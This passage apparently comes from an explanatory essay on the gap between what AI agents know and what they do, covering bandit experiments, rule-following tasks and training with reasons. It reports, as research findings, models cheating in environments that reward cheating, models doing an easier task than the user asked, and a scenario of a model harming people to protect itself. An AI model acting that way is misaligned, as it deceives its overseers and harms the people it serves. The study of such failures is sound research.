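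There is some evidence that models' old habits interfere with following new rules. In the number puzzle 2048, models followed rules that matched the usual aim of the game, such as getting a high score, far more often than a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. GPT-6 Astra completed 49%, 49% and 76% of computer tasks under three alternative rules, but only 38% under all three.

### Calculating the best choice and making another

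Pressing a button takes no dexterity, so a simpler test can show whether difficult execution is the whole story. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a row of buttons, each paying a random reward around its own fixed average. The model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could. A good player tries every button before settling on a favourite. A standard method, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", gives each button the value

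U(a) = m(a) + √(c / n(a))

where m(a) is the average reward from button a so far, n(a) is the number of presses, and c controls how much the player explores. With c = 1, a button that has averaged 0.6 over four presses is worth 1.1, and one that paid 0.3 on its only press is worth 1.3, so the player should press the second. An untried button has infinite value and always comes first.

Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the values and then act on them. It identified the best button in 87% of its calculations. After those correct calculations, it pressed the best button only 21% of the time. In another 58% of cases it made what they call a greedy choice, pressing the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. They counted a choice as greedy only if it wasn't also the best choice overall, so each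 time the model passed over an untried button that the method ranked higher.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which wrote out their reasoning before each press. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the share of the ten buttons that it tried at least once rose from about 40% to a little over 50%, after an initial fall. Both models also lost less reward relative to the best possible play. Schmied and colleagues say that this narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train. Their results therefore show that reinforcement learning made the smaller models explore more, but not how often a trained model still calculates one choice and makes another.

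Some failures in the same study occurred because the model couldn't identify the legal moves. After reinforcement learning at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the smallest model averaged 0.75 points per game when the prompt listed the legal moves and 0.45 when it didn't, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1.

### Reasons, competing rewards and difficult tasks

Difficulty accounts for much of the gap in *ICLWorld*. Liu and colleagues graded their tasks by how hard they were to carry out, regardless of the rule, and GPT-6 Astra's success on computer tasks fell from 89% on easy ones to between 51% and 62% on hard ones. Better judgement can't help an agent that fails because it drops the block. But difficulty doesn't explain the gap in the button tasks, and it explains little of the gap in file reading. There, the models could follow the method the user had asked for but by default did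 something easier. After one corrective message from the user, they followed the method in all 30 sessions.

The clearest evidence that reward affects whether a model takes the easier action comes from the button task. When Schmied and colleagues added 1 point for trying each new button during reinforcement learning, the share of buttons that the smallest model tried rose from 50% to 70%. The bonus increased what the model gained by exploring, but taught it nothing new about which buttons gave high rewards. Removing the batch tool in Shin's file-reading task had a similar effect, raising compliance from zero to 75%, although the user's instruction had not changed.

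Rewards may also limit the success with advice. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating, and they call for rewards that agree with the constitution. A honeypot tempts the model within a single prompt, but an agent that earned a better customer rating for every late cash refund, over thousands of training episodes, would face a much stronger pull. Nobody has tested whether the effect of practice at giving advice would survive such training.

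The case for reasons is strongest when the demonstrations fit more than one rule. Schmied and colleagues also trained the smallest model to imitate a perfect UCB player, once with the player's calculations written out and once with only its choices. Both versions played about as well as the expert. They learned from 1.6 million presses in games just like the test, so an explanation could add little. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, tested their advice-trained model in situations quite unlike its training. A refusal without a reason could reflect either "don't sabotage this rival" or "don't harm people to protect yourself", and a reason helps to tell the two apart.

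An experiment to settle this would train separate agents on the same dilemmas, each with a different kind of answer: the verdict alone, the verdict with its reasons, or the verdict with reasons taken from another case. The shop could do the same with refund disputes. It would then have to let each agent handle real requests from before and after the deadline, in case the explanations had taught it to avoid giving refunds at all.
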